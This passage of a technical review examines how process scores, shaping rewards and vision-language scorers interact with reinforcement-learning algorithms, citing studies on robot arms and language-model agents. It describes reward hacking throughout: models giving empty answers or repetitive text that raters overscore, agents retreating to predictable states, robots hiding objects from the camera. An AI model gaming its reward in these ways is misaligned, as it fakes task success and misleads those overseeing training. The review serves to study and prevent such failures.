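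Müller and Kudenko compared the two uses of a score on simulated robot arms. They used small vision-language models to judge which of two images was closer to the goal, then trained a network on the answers. Some arms received the network's output directly as a reward, and others received it as a potential of at most 0.9. Both groups also received the simulator's own reward for success. The two forms did about equally well on opening a window and a microwave. The direct reward hindered learning and could lead to suboptimal policies on pressing a button, turning on a burner and flipping a light switch. The potential did better than the success reward alone on all five tasks.

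The potential also helped when the labels were bad. For opening a drawer and a door, the model's choices were right about 48% of the time, no better than always picking the first image, yet the arms still did slightly better than with the success-only reward. In another test on the door task, a simulated labeller gave the wrong answer every time. The arms learned slowly at first but eventually overtook those without shaping. The theorem explains why they could still learn the task, but not why they overtook the others. Müller and Kudenko suspect that even misdirected exploration was better than aimless movement. That advantage is unlikely to carry over to tasks where success is harder to reach by chance. All of these arms had a true success signal from the simulator, which a real arm often lacks.

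### Summed and minimum credit in text reasoning

Some process scores rate the quality of each step instead of measuring overall progress. Two proposals for using such scores safely come from work on language models that solve problems in text, and neither is supported by evidence from robots.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems with a process reward model that rated each reasoning step. The usual return adds up the ratings of all later steps, so its possible range grows with the number of steps. In one example, the reward model gave high ratings to the opening remarks about how to approach the problem and low ratings to the solution, which contained errors. Summing the ratings made the opening remarks more probable and the solution steps less probable, and the language model learned to discuss problems without solving them.

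They use the minimum rating instead. Every step up to and including the worst one gets a return equal to the lowest rating in the answer, and later steps get 0. Adding more high-rated steps therefore doesn't raise the return. In practice, they multiply each rating by a weight close to 1 for the worst step and close to 0 for the others, and leave the rest of the training code unchanged.

With summed credit, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. With minimum credit, the average reached 49.3 using process ratings alone, 48.3 using only a checker of final answers, and 53.3 using the ratings plus a checker for a tenth of the problems. But when the ratings were the sole reward, minimum credit only delayed reward hacking. At around step 270, the model began to give empty or irrelevant answers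 such as "Thank you", which the process model rated highly. The 49.3 comes from the best saved checkpoint, so it does not reflect this later failure.

The most abrupt failure in the paper took five gradient steps and happened under minimum credit. In this run, Cheng and colleagues had doubled the process rewards and combined them with the answer checker. Up to step 360, all the long, repetitive answers were wrong. At step 361 the checker started to accept some of these answers, and by step 365 both reward and accuracy had dropped sharply. Giving such answers no reward did not help much, because the model learned forms of repetition that the detector missed. False positives in the outcome reward triggered the failure, and no method of dividing process credit among the steps would have removed them.

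Minimum credit would only partly help with the arm hovering over the bowl. If the episode starts there and the rewards are levels, hovering is worth 0.9, success 1 and a drop 0.3. The arm no longer gains by prolonging the episode, but letting go is still better only if its probability of success, p, exceeds 6/7. In a full episode, the lowest progress score usually comes at the start, so almost every later step would get no credit. The method requires ratings of individual steps, such as whether a grasp was secure, rather than a running measure of progress.

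In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea of taking back process rewards for use with text, where rewards are usually not discounted. They subtract the episode's average process reward from each step's process reward. Ratings of 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, for example, become −0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and −0.2. The adjusted rewards always sum to zero, so an answer's total reward equals its outcome reward however many highly rated steps it contains. A second method, ADOPS, lowers the process rewards of wrong answers and raises those of right ones just enough to keep the right ones ahead.

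Both methods were tested on about 84,000 recorded answers to 5,750 questions. With the original process rewards, about 30% of the answers with the highest total reward for their question were wrong. Both methods reduced this to zero and gave every correct answer the highest total. These results confirm the algebra. But no model was trained with the new rewards, so the test doesn't show whether learning becomes faster or more stable.

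The benefit depends on the learning algorithm. Some algorithms give every step of an episode the same credit, based on the episode's total reward. Process rewards that sum to zero don't change that total, so such an algorithm would learn exactly what it learns from the outcome alone. The same is true of potential-based shaping without discounting when all episodes start from the same state. Either method can speed up learning only if the algorithm credits each step separately.

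## How the learning algorithm amplifies small score errors

The damage a score error does depends partly on the learning algorithm. In one experiment, agents given a small extra reward succeeded 1% of the time under one version of an algorithm and 52% of the time under another version that differed only by a single division.

### Errors in a policy gradient

A policy-gradient method changes the policy in proportion to

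average of [(score − baseline) × ∇ log π(a)]

where π(a) is the probability of action a, and ∇ log π(a) is the change to the network that would make that action more probable. If the score is the grounded return plus an error e, the update contains an unwanted part:

average of [e × ∇ log π(a)]

A scoring error that doesn't depend on the action has no effect on the policy update on average, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 and an equal push on every action cancels out. Slow changes in the room's lighting might add an error of this kind. In a finite batch the cancellation is only approximate, but the remaining noise shrinks as the batch grows. If the error varies with the action, it moves the policy towards whatever the scorer overrates, and a larger batch makes the estimate of that wrong direction more precise without correcting it.

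Random verifier mistakes add noise to the update and also shrink its useful part by the factor J from the section on optimisation. They shrink it because a false positive can occur only on a failure, so even a random one depends on the outcome and therefore on the action.

Suppose the arm lowers the block into the bowl in 20% of episodes, holds it in front of the camera in 5% and misses in 75%. In the simplest kind of policy, each behaviour has its own adjustable preference. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows that each preference changes at a rate equal to the behaviour's probability times its advantage.

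| Behaviour | Probability | Push with correct scores | Push if the camera view scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the block in | 20% | +0.16 | +0.15 |
| Holds it before the camera | 5% | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Misses | 75% | −0.15 | −0.19 |

The false positive hardly changes how strongly training pushes the agent towards the bowl, but it makes training encourage the camera behaviour instead of discouraging it. That encouragement then grows as the behaviour becomes more common.

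A scoring error on a very rare behaviour has little effect because the update it causes is proportional to the behaviour's probability. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error barely changes the policy over a fixed amount of training if the behaviour is rare enough at the start, but the required initial probability shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. An error also tends to do little harm if the wrong score is still below the policy's average score. If the average is 0.5, a failure that scores 0.1 instead of 0 still becomes less probable. Early in training, when the average is close to 0, the same score makes the failure more probable.

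Even a correct score can slow learning. If the arm often drops the block from above (a correct score of 0.5) and rarely lowers it in (0.8), it may settle on dropping it. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre output can gain probability during training and stall progress for an arbitrarily long time, so scoring it too low can speed up learning. Their proofs cover simple policies that choose one output for a single input, a much simpler case than an arm issuing 200 commands.

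### A critic spreads errors to earlier states

A critic learns partly from its own predictions for later states (bootstrapping), so a false reward spreads back to earlier states just as a real one does.

Suppose holding the block in front of the camera earns a false reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, the critic's prediction for the state twenty steps earlier eventually approaches 0.82. Turning the arm towards the camera then gets a positive advantage long before the false reward occurs. Checking the scores at those early steps would not reveal the error, because those scores are correct.

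The error is much larger if the episode continues and the arm can collect the false reward at every step. The prediction for the camera view then approaches 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while a real success that ends the episode is worth at most 1. Real scorers overrate states that a robot can stay in. Lee and colleagues found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, gave the full score to an episode that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel and not clearly placed on it.

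Overestimates also spread more easily than underestimates, which spread only when they affect every good action. Many actor-critic methods train the policy to choose the action with the highest predicted value, so the critic's target for one state depends on the highest predicted value in the next. Suppose two actions in the next state each have a true value of 0.6. If the critic estimates one at 0.9, the earlier state's target is too high by about 0.3. If it instead estimates one at 0.3, the policy can still choose the other at 0.6, and no error spreads.

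In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) used DDPG, an actor-critic method, to train a simulated arm to move its gripper to a target, and flipped some of the rewards at random. The arm still learned when the rate of false negatives was very high, but its performance fell sharply as the rate of false positives rose.

Part of this difference may come from the unequal numbers of the two kinds of error. If the gripper is at the target in 20 of 1,000 steps, flipping 10% of each kind of reward creates 98 false positives and 2 false negatives. Lin and colleagues also did not track how the errors moved through the critic, so the experiment is consistent with the explanation above but does not test it.

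### Stored rewards become out of date

Robot time is expensive, so actor-critic methods often store past experience and train on it many times. Each stored entry contains an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation. If a developer retrains the scorer during the run, perhaps after noticing the camera trick, the old entries keep their old rewards. Suppose 90% of the stored entries for the camera view have a reward of 0.9 from the old scorer and 10% have a reward of 0.1 from the new one. The critic will learn a reward of about 0.82 for that view, which is much closer to the old reward than the new one.

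The solution is relabelling, which means running the new scorer on the stored observations and overwriting the old rewards. (Lin and colleagues use the word differently, to mean replacing the goal of a past attempt with whatever the arm reached.) Relabelling is possible only if the developer has kept the images or clips the scorer needs. It can also be slow, since 100,000 frames at 20 scores per second take about 83 minutes. An option that takes less compute is to store the scorer's version with each reward and rescore an out-of-date entry only when the algorithm next draws it for training.

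After the rewards are relabelled, the critic still uses its old predictions as targets, so its error disappears gradually, starting with the states closest to the false reward. In the meantime, the policy can keep learning from wrong advantages, so it makes sense to train the critic alone on the relabelled data for a while before updating the policy again.

Methods that discard each batch after using it avoid most of this problem. In *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained a process reward model alongside the policy and used the latest version to score each new batch. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the success rate was 76.6% with the outcome reward alone, 81.3% when they added the process and outcome rewards before computing advantages, and 89.1% when they computed a separate advantage from each reward and added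 those. These are single runs, but they suggest that performance depends on where in the calculation the process score is added.

### Dividing by the group's spread

GRPO needs no critic, because it compares attempts at the same task with one another:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

The constant ε is tiny, often 0.000001, and prevents division by zero. The table shows the result for groups of four attempts.

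| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Four failures, no bonus | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Four failures, small bonuses | 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Four failures, bonuses ten times smaller | 0, 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| One success, three failures | 10, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 1.73, −0.580, −0.577, −0.575 |

The policy learns nothing from the group in the top row. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) treats such groups as a fault in the method. Adding a small process score would let the policy learn from them, but the size of that score no longer matters after the division. The best of four failures gets an advantage of 1.34, not far below the 1.73 of a success.

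In the bottom row, the success makes the standard deviation much larger, so neighbouring failures differ by only about 0.002. In the rows with bonuses alone they differ by 0.89, nearly 400 times as much. A scorer's small errors therefore matter most when the whole group fails. An arm that succeeds in 1% of attempts will fail all four in 96% of groups, compared with 66% at a success rate of 10% and 6% at 50%. Early in training, most of the update can come from score differences of a few hundredths between failed attempts. Random differences largely cancel out across groups, but if the scorer consistently rates one kind of failure slightly higher, the arm learns to fail in that way.

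Dividing by the standard deviation is useful because it gives a rare success a large advantage, but it also makes this advantage sensitive to false positives. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) shows that with random verifier errors, the average advantages of correct and wrong answers differ by J/σ, where J is the difference in their average raw rewards and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. At a success rate of 1%, a perfect verifier gives a difference of about 10. The verifier from the earlier precision table, which passes 90% of successes and 5% of failures, gives about 3.6. It keeps 85% of the difference in raw rewards but only 36% of the difference in advantages, because its false positives increase σ.

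In Rad and colleagues' model, random errors slow learning but do not stop it as long as J is positive. In practice, training can fail even when J is positive. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which the language model Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

### The dark room experiments

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how destructive the division can be in long tasks. Language-model agents with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters played ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. They received a reward of 10 for finishing a task within 50 steps and 0 otherwise. The 4-billion-parameter agent also trained on WebShop, where the final reward ranged from 0 to 1 depending on how well the purchase matched the request.

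At each step, the agent also had to predict a few features of its next observation, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program compared the prediction with the game's actual reply and computed an accuracy Φ between 0 and 1. The agent then received the change in accuracy multiplied by a coefficient λ:

extra reward = λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), with λ = 0.1

These rewards add up to at most 0.1 over an episode, a hundredth of the reward for finishing an ALFWorld task. They resemble potential-based shaping, but the guarantee does not apply because Φ depends on the agent's own predictions.

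All eleven runs that kept this reward and GRPO's usual division collapsed, nine on ALFWorld and two on WebShop. This count excludes an artificial puzzle game in which the agents hardly ever succeeded anyway. In the ALFWorld runs, prediction accuracy rose to about 1 and success fell to about 0. The 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate reached 34% at training step 25, began to fall around step 45 and was zero by step 85. Without the prediction reward, the same model ended at 49.5%. Runs with groups of 8 or 16 attempts also collapsed.

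An agent can predict every reply if it stays in one place and repeats the same action, and the collapsed agents did roughly that. In a replay, a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent repeated its previous action 93% of the time and visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy agent. The title refers to the philosophical puzzle of why agents that try to minimise surprise don't simply retreat to a dark room and stay there.

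### Why a smaller coefficient did not help

When every attempt in a group fails, attempt i has the reward

Rᵢ = C + λsᵢ − pᵢ

where C is the same for all attempts, sᵢ is the total change in prediction accuracy and pᵢ is the penalty for invalid commands. Subtracting the group mean removes C. If the prediction rewards account for nearly all of the remaining spread, then

advantage ≈ λ(sᵢ − s̄) / (λσₛ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σₛ

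and λ cancels. It starts to matter again only when the prediction rewards become so small that the penalties, or the constant ε, make up a similar share of the denominator.

Wang tested this with coefficients λ of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages in failed groups were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and all three runs collapsed. The baseline runs had the same penalties and never collapsed, which suggests that the prediction reward was responsible. The results at different λ don't prove this on their own, because λ would also have no effect if the penalties made up nearly all of the spread.

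Advantages this large are impossible in a group of four numbers, where Wang's formula gives a limit of 1.5. (The table above uses a slightly different standard deviation, with a limit of 1.73.) The large advantages arose because the software pooled every step of the four episodes, up to 200 numbers, which raises the limit to about 14. It standardised the changes in accuracy at single steps, which vary a lot, rather than the episode totals, so the advantages could be large even though the totals stay below 0.1.

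The collapse also reinforced itself. As the agent sought out predictable situations, it succeeded less often. This left more groups with no successes, which gave the prediction reward more influence. Wang tracked the share of groups with no successes in two runs, and it reached 100% at about the time success reached zero.

On WebShop, agents get partial scores, so no group consists entirely of zero scores, but the runs still failed. In a shop with 1,000 products, success stayed near 1%, compared with a baseline of 60.4%. In the full shop, the agent kept up with its baseline for about 60 steps and then fell to zero. Wang attributes these failures to prediction rewards varying more within a group than task scores did, which makes an all-failed group only the extreme case, where task scores do not vary at all.

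### Removing only the standard deviation

To find the cause, Wang trained the 4-billion-parameter agent on ALFWorld with several algorithms. The table gives the average success rate over the last six tests of each run.

| Algorithm | With prediction reward | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.0% | 49.5% |
| GRPO without the division | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| GRPO, ignoring groups in which every attempt fails | 39.6% | not run |
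| GiGPO, which also compares single steps and keeps the division | 0.0% | not run |
| RLOO, which only subtracts the mean of the other attempts | 40.6% | 44.8% |
| REINFORCE++, which standardises over the whole batch | 48.4% | 55.2% |
| PPO, which uses a critic | 37.5% | not run |

Removing only the division by the group's standard deviation restored the agent to its baseline. The only other algorithm that collapsed also divided by the standard deviation within a group. Standardising over the whole batch did not cause a collapse, probably because successes elsewhere in the batch keep the standard deviation large. Most of these figures come from single runs, so the smaller differences mean little, but the gap between 1% and 52% is too large to be noise.

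The prediction reward did not help the agent even when it was harmless. In a larger evaluation on 140 games, GRPO without the division scored 52.9% with the prediction reward and 57.9% without it. Wang also used the correct predictions as extra training text, without a reward. Average success on those games rose from 44.1% to 59.5%, but training on shuffled predictions or random words did at least as well, so the gain did not come from learning how the game works. Two of three runs with the 8-billion-parameter model also collapsed under this method.

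Removing the division worked only when done from the start of training. When Wang removed it from a run whose success rate had been zero for 70 steps, the next 11 tests were also zero. By then every attempt failed, so the task reward gave the agent nothing to learn from. Lowering λ slowly to zero did not prevent the collapse, but setting it to zero before the decline began left the agent with a 40.1% success rate.

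A program checked the predictions against the game's actual replies, so these experiments isolate the effect of the division but do not measure how a language model's mistakes as a judge would affect training. The agents also acted through text, not motor commands, and all the main runs used one family of models, Qwen3. The same algebra applies to a robot arm scored by a vision-language model, since the model will usually give slightly different scores to two failed attempts. Whether the arm's training would collapse depends on which behaviour those differences favour.

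### Which extra rewards are dangerous

Wang proposes judging an extra reward by its variance over the course of training. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, an extra reward of any size is dangerous if it keeps varying within groups while its variation dominates the advantages.

Several other rewards test this criterion. One rewarded agents for reporting confidence. They soon reported it every time, so the reward became constant, subtracting the group mean cancelled it, and the run did not collapse. Another rewarded only increases in prediction accuracy. Wang expected this to be safe because accuracy should have stopped increasing once the agent predicted well, but it kept fluctuating around 0.92 and success ended at 28.1%. A third reward, for recalling earlier observations, also kept varying, but the agent ended level with its baseline.

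The most informative test replaced the prediction score with random noise of the same variance. Success fell to 23.4%, about half the baseline, but the agent never collapsed completely. Because the noise was unrelated to the agent's actions, it could slow learning but not teach a particular bad habit. The criterion therefore cannot predict which varying rewards will cause a collapse, although it covers every collapse that a reward did cause. Wang suspects that a complete collapse also requires a useless behaviour that earns the maximum score, as standing still does for predictions. The study also offers an early-warning rule for these collapses.

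Process scores can work under the same kind of division. Liu and colleagues used GRPO for a role-playing task and divided both the outcome and the process rewards by their standard deviations. Their agents scored 8.42 out of 10 for reaching their goals, slightly above the 8.31 with plain GRPO. They retrained their process reward model during the run on the outcomes of the latest episodes, so its scores were less likely to favour a useless behaviour. Their WebShop runs used RLOO by default, so they do not conflict with Wang's results.

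### A penalty for long answers

The same failure occurs in a much shorter task. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained a small language model on school mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1, and every answer lost up to 0.3 for its length, so the shortest answer in a group of wrong ones had the highest reward. Over 40 steps of GRPO, accuracy fell from about 71.5% to an average of about 8% across four runs, and answers shrank to a few words or less. In a single run without the division, final accuracy was 71.8%.

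Ignoring groups without a correct answer also prevented the collapse, but a setting in the training software can undo this protection without the user noticing. The software can skip groups in which all attempts have the same value of a number the user chooses. When Yu chose correctness, accuracy ended at 75.4%. When Yu chose the reward, which included the length penalty, the values differed within almost every group of wrong answers, so the software skipped almost none of these groups and accuracy ended at 4.0%. The correctness check did not have to be perfect, since using it still gave about 75.6% accuracy with about 15% of its results flipped at random.

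Amplification did not always make accuracy collapse. When Yu instead rewarded longer wrong answers, or wrong answers in the right format, accuracy was still above 73% after 40 steps. A longer answer can still be correct, whereas cutting an answer down to one word usually removes the solution. Similarly, a robot arm could probably still learn its task if the scorer slightly favored slow movements, but not if it slightly favored having the block in front of the camera.

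The risk also depends on how often every attempt in a group fails. A larger model already solved 91% of the same problems, and at most one group in 32 contained no correct answer, so there were few such groups for the length penalty to affect. When a robot arm can barely grasp the block, nearly every group contains only failures, and developers are also most likely to add a process score at this stage.

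## What happens when robots are trained on these scores

Only a few robot studies have recorded both the score and true success while training a policy. When training failed in these studies, either the score rose but the robot never learned the task, or the score stayed so low and flat that the robot had little to learn from.

### Forty tasks without a true reward

Schroeder and colleagues did the largest set of such runs, using their progress model, SOLE-R1, as the only reward for 40 manipulation tasks. Six tasks were on a real robot arm and the rest were in four simulators. Each policy started with random actions and learned by an actor-critic method from two camera views and the arm's position, without demonstrations or task-specific tuning. The simulator or a person measured success, but the policy never received the result.

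SOLE-R1 is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters. At each step it writes a short passage about what has changed in the images and whether the change helps, then scores progress from −100 to 100. Its training data included about 1.2 million such passages from 41,000 robot videos, many of which showed mistakes.

Robots trained on SOLE-R1's scores reached at least 50% success on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with 7 tasks for GPT-5's scores and 5 for Gemini's. Specialised reward models that give a score without written reasoning, including Robometer and RoboReward, produced almost no success outside the Meta-World simulator.

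Succeeding at 24 tasks is a real achievement for robots that started from random movement, but the measure of success was generous. An episode counted as a success if the robot met the goal at any moment, even if the arm dropped the block into the bowl and then knocked it out. Each real-robot result also comes from a single training run. The paper does not compare these results with the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward, so some of the other 16 tasks may have been too hard for the algorithm with any scorer.

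### Reward hacking and signal-limited failure

To find out why tasks failed, Schroeder and colleagues plotted two numbers for each final policy: the highest progress the scorer predicted in an episode and the highest true reward in an episode, each averaged over episodes. They classified a failure as reward hacking if the predicted progress was high but the true reward was low, and as signal-limited if both were low.

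When GPT-5 or a Gemini model supplied the scores, training failed mainly through reward hacking. The robots learned to produce images that these models scored too highly, for example by hiding an object behind the gripper so that it seemed to have been lifted. SOLE-R1's failures were more often signal-limited, meaning that its scores usually marked the task as unfinished but were too flat or noisy to guide the robot further. The paper shows this split only in plots, so the exact number of tasks in each group is unclear.

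Using the highest prediction in an episode probably makes reward hacking look more common than it is. If a scorer wrongly reports completion in 5% of frames at random, a 20-frame episode has a 64% chance of containing at least one error, even if the policy has not learned to cause one. However, the authors watched recordings and saw robots exploiting particular mistakes, so random errors cannot explain all of these failures.

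The scorer can be correct in a signal-limited failure, since an arm that never touches the block should get a low score. But in many of SOLE-R1's signal-limited failures, the predicted progress also correlated poorly with the true progress. The scores gave the robot little indication of which attempts were slightly better, and it kept hovering near an object, tapping a handle or grasping the same thing.

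More training could help a robot whose reward signal is weak but correct, but if the robot has found a way to exploit errors in the scorer, more training will usually make it better at exploiting them.

### Errors in individual frames

Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 episodes by hand and assigned each failure to its main cause.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
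|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not determine an object's state | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Gave credit for appearing close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The sample is small, so differences of a few points mean little. The large gap in the fourth row is consistent with the plots, since invented successes make reward hacking possible. The first three errors occurred with every scorer, and all three are more serious when a task depends on contact.

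The scorer can easily miss brief events because it receives only some of the frames. Between two frames, a latch may release or a finger may first touch a handle, and a button press may change very few pixels. A missed frame matters little when a robot is carrying an object across a table, because the next one shows nearly the same thing. But in a contact task, a single brief event can decide the outcome. If the scorer misses the gripper catching the handle, the action that caused it gets no reward.

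An object's state can also be hidden. The gripper may cover the block it is holding, and an almost fully inserted plug can look the same as a properly seated one. SOLE-R1 tended to give low scores in these cases, which made it harder to exploit but also withheld reward for near misses that the robot needed to build on. Force measurements could settle some of these cases, but the experiments did not use the force sensors in the real arms' wrists. Liang and colleagues describe the same limit in Robometer, which cannot detect an unstable grasp until its effects become visible.

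The third error is giving credit for proximity or alignment, such as when a gripper is near a handle it has not pulled. SOLE-R1 usually gave these states a moderate score. Getting close is most of a simple reaching task, but the last few millimetres are the hard part of inserting a pipe, and a pipe resting against the rim of the hole looks almost inserted. Because SOLE-R1's reward is the level of progress itself, the arm may learn to stay there, as in the hovering example.

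### Training SOLE-R1 without reasoning or failures

Schroeder and colleagues retrained their model with parts of its training removed and then repeated the robot experiments.

In the first test, the model was trained to output only the progress number, without the written reasoning. The robots did worse, and more of the failures were signal-limited. The progress score stayed flat for long stretches and then jumped, and it often didn't change when the fingers closed on an object. Reasoning therefore helped, but the test doesn't show how, because it removed the reasoning from both training and scoring. The benefit may come from learning to describe small changes rather than from writing the descriptions each time.

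In the second test, the model was trained on expert robot videos but not on the recordings of real mistakes. Its training data still included videos with some segments reversed, so it could not learn that progress always rises. Reward hacking increased substantially. Robots learned to hover near objects, line them up without finishing the task, or block the camera's view of a failure.

The likely reason is that in an expert video, a gripper beside a drawer handle is nearly always about to open the drawer, so a model can learn to treat the gripper's position as progress. Reversing the video does not correct this, because it shows the same positions in a different order. The full training set contained simulated episodes in which random actions interrupted an expert's movement, so it also included grippers that reached the handle but failed to open the drawer.

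Removing the general training on spatial relations and on changes between images also lowered success and increased reward hacking. The resulting model was more sensitive to camera angle and to the appearance of the scene. The paper plots the results of all three tests without giving counts, as it does for the main results, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

### Scores that arrive more slowly than actions

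Written reasoning takes time. In a speed test by Schroeder and colleagues, SOLE-R1 took about 1 second per frame on one high-end graphics processor. GPT-5 took about 9 seconds and Gemini 3 Pro about 8, both through their public interfaces. Scoring every step of a 200-command attempt would take SOLE-R1 more than three minutes and GPT-5 about half an hour. The scoring is also hard to run in parallel, because the model needs its previous estimate to produce the next one.

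The real-robot experiments avoided this problem by using slow actions. The policy chose one action per second, which could move the gripper up to 20 cm along each axis, and a conventional controller split each action into 100 smaller steps. The policy could not rotate the gripper and could only open or close it fully. A separate computer scored the finished episodes, so the arm did not have to wait for each score. Although GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored only half of the frames, their experiments took up to five hours, compared with two for SOLE-R1.

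These runs therefore show that a policy can learn where to move the gripper from a slow scorer's scores, but they provide much less evidence about policies that control contact many times a second.

When the policy acts more often than the scorer can respond, Schroeder and colleagues fill in the missing rewards by linear interpolation, which draws a straight line between two scores. Suppose the arm carries the block at 20 commands per second and the scorer gives one score per second. The first score is 0.8 and the next is 0.2, because the block slipped out at command 18. Interpolation lowers the reward by 0.03 with each command, so all the commands before the slip look worse than they were. Command 17, for example, receives 0.29, although the grip was still good.

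Interpolation can also hide a mistake completely. If the arm drops the block and picks it up again within that second, both scores are 0.8 and every command in between gets 0.8. If the reward is the change in score, all 20 commands get the same reward whatever each one did.

Some of this misplaced credit cancels out over many episodes, because the block slips at different moments, but the arm needs more episodes to learn the same thing. An interpolated reward also depends on the next score, and therefore on commands the arm has not yet given. This violates the conditions that make potential-based shaping safe.

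Other robot projects use fewer scores. Lee and colleagues gave one reward at the end of each episode. This avoids interpolation, but the algorithm must then infer which commands affected the reward. Liang and colleagues added frame-by-frame rewards to stored episodes in the background while the robot kept working.

### Rising reward, no success

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* gives the simplest example of reward hacking. In a simulated task called Assemble-Nut, a robot arm has to pick up a nut and fit it onto a peg. A general vision-language model was given the video and the task description and asked whether the robot had succeeded, and a policy was trained on its answers alone. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task in five runs.

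The model often reported success too early, in some cases as soon as the robot had picked up the nut, which is necessary but much easier than fitting it onto the peg. Once picking up the nut earned the full reward, learning the rest of the task would not increase it. A test on complete demonstrations could easily miss this error, but the truncation test described earlier would expose it.

This result covers one task and one way of asking the question, so it does not show how often such failures occur. In the same paper, rewriting the instruction using a few demonstrations greatly reduced the problem.

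### Model scores and human rewards on a real arm

Lee and colleagues compared model scores directly with human judgement. They started with a robot policy that had learned from demonstrations and could occasionally do two new tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and pulling out a drawer. They trained the policy for 6,000 steps with each source of reward and then tested it in 20 trials per task.

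| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward clearly helped on both tasks, while Gemini helped only on the drawer task. The gap between RoboReward and the person's rewards is less certain. With 20 trials, a measured success rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate of 27% to 73%, and a measured 75% with 51% to 91%. The rewards also differed in form, since the person gave 0 or 1 while the models gave grades from 1 to 5.

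The paper illustrates Gemini's mistakes with three episodes. In one false positive, the gripper missed the drawer handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave it 5 out of 5. In a false negative, the robot opened the drawer, but the model gave it only 2 out of 5. The third is the episode described earlier, with the monkey held above the towel.

When Gemini was then asked to describe the same videos, it identified the objects correctly in both but got the decisive moment wrong. It described the failed drawer attempt as fingers closing around the handle and the robot pulling the box, neither of which the video clearly showed. Its description of the successful attempt ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle. These episodes were chosen as illustrations, so they do not give an error rate.

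RoboReward makes similar mistakes, and Liang and colleagues counted some of them during training. Their robot started with a policy that succeeded 20% of the time at moving a bowl from a dish rack to the table. The reward model also ended each attempt that it classified as a success. The smaller version of RoboReward classified 6 attempts correctly as successes and 45 wrongly, often because the robot had moved some other object. Robometer classified 18 attempts as successes, all correctly. After training, the robot succeeded 55% of the time with RoboReward and 85% with Robometer.

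Surprisingly, the robot improved even though only 12% of the reported successes were real. The training method probably helped. Both teams used DSRL, which leaves the original policy unchanged and learns which random inputs to feed it, so the robot can only make movements that the original policy can already produce. Like the KL penalty, this makes it harder to find behaviour that the scorer wrongly rewards, but it also limits what the robot can learn.

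False positives did more damage in a two-stage task, in which the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. RoboReward often gave full marks when the corn landed near the pot, and the system then moved on to the lid. After training, the robot often dropped the corn in the dish rack, and its success rate was still 20%. Training with Robometer raised the success rate to 70%.

### Does the movement itself become unstable?

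Success rates do not measure how smoothly an arm moves, and there is little evidence on this question. The repeated tapping and regrasping in SOLE-R1's failed runs suggests that a flat or noisy score can leave a robot moving back and forth without progress. But this evidence comes from watching videos, not from measurements of jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) or contact force. The controller on the real arms also smoothed each movement, so it could have hidden some of the instability in the policy's commands.

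The best evidence about motor control comes from simulated robots with deliberately faulty rewards. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, changed three standard tasks so that certain movements earned a false bonus:

- Ant, a four-legged robot, received a bonus when it moved forward with high contact forces. This imitated a motion sensor that gives false readings under hard impacts.
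- HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, received one when its front was low and its speed was high, as if an optical speed sensor had failed.
- Reacher, a simple arm, received 50 points for staying in a small region for 15 consecutive frames.

TD3, an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, learned to exploit the bonus in all three tasks. Its recorded return was high, but it performed worse at the intended task than the same algorithm trained on the true reward. The results cover ten runs per task. A new method prevented most of the damage by rejecting suspicious experience before the robot learned from it.

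Random movement rarely triggered these bonuses, yet the robots still found them. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, by contrast, rare triggers that appeared with wrong answers tended to disappear during training. Ant and HalfCheetah probably found their bonuses because both bonuses required speed, which the real task also rewarded, so learning to run brought the robots closer to triggering them. A reward error that robots approach as they improve at the real task can therefore be dangerous even if an untrained robot almost never encounters it.

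These experiments show that a motor-learning algorithm will adopt violent movement if it earns a higher reward, but not that a vision-language model would give it one, because the researchers built in the faults and used no such model. Opryshko and colleagues also measured returns, not how smooth the movement was.

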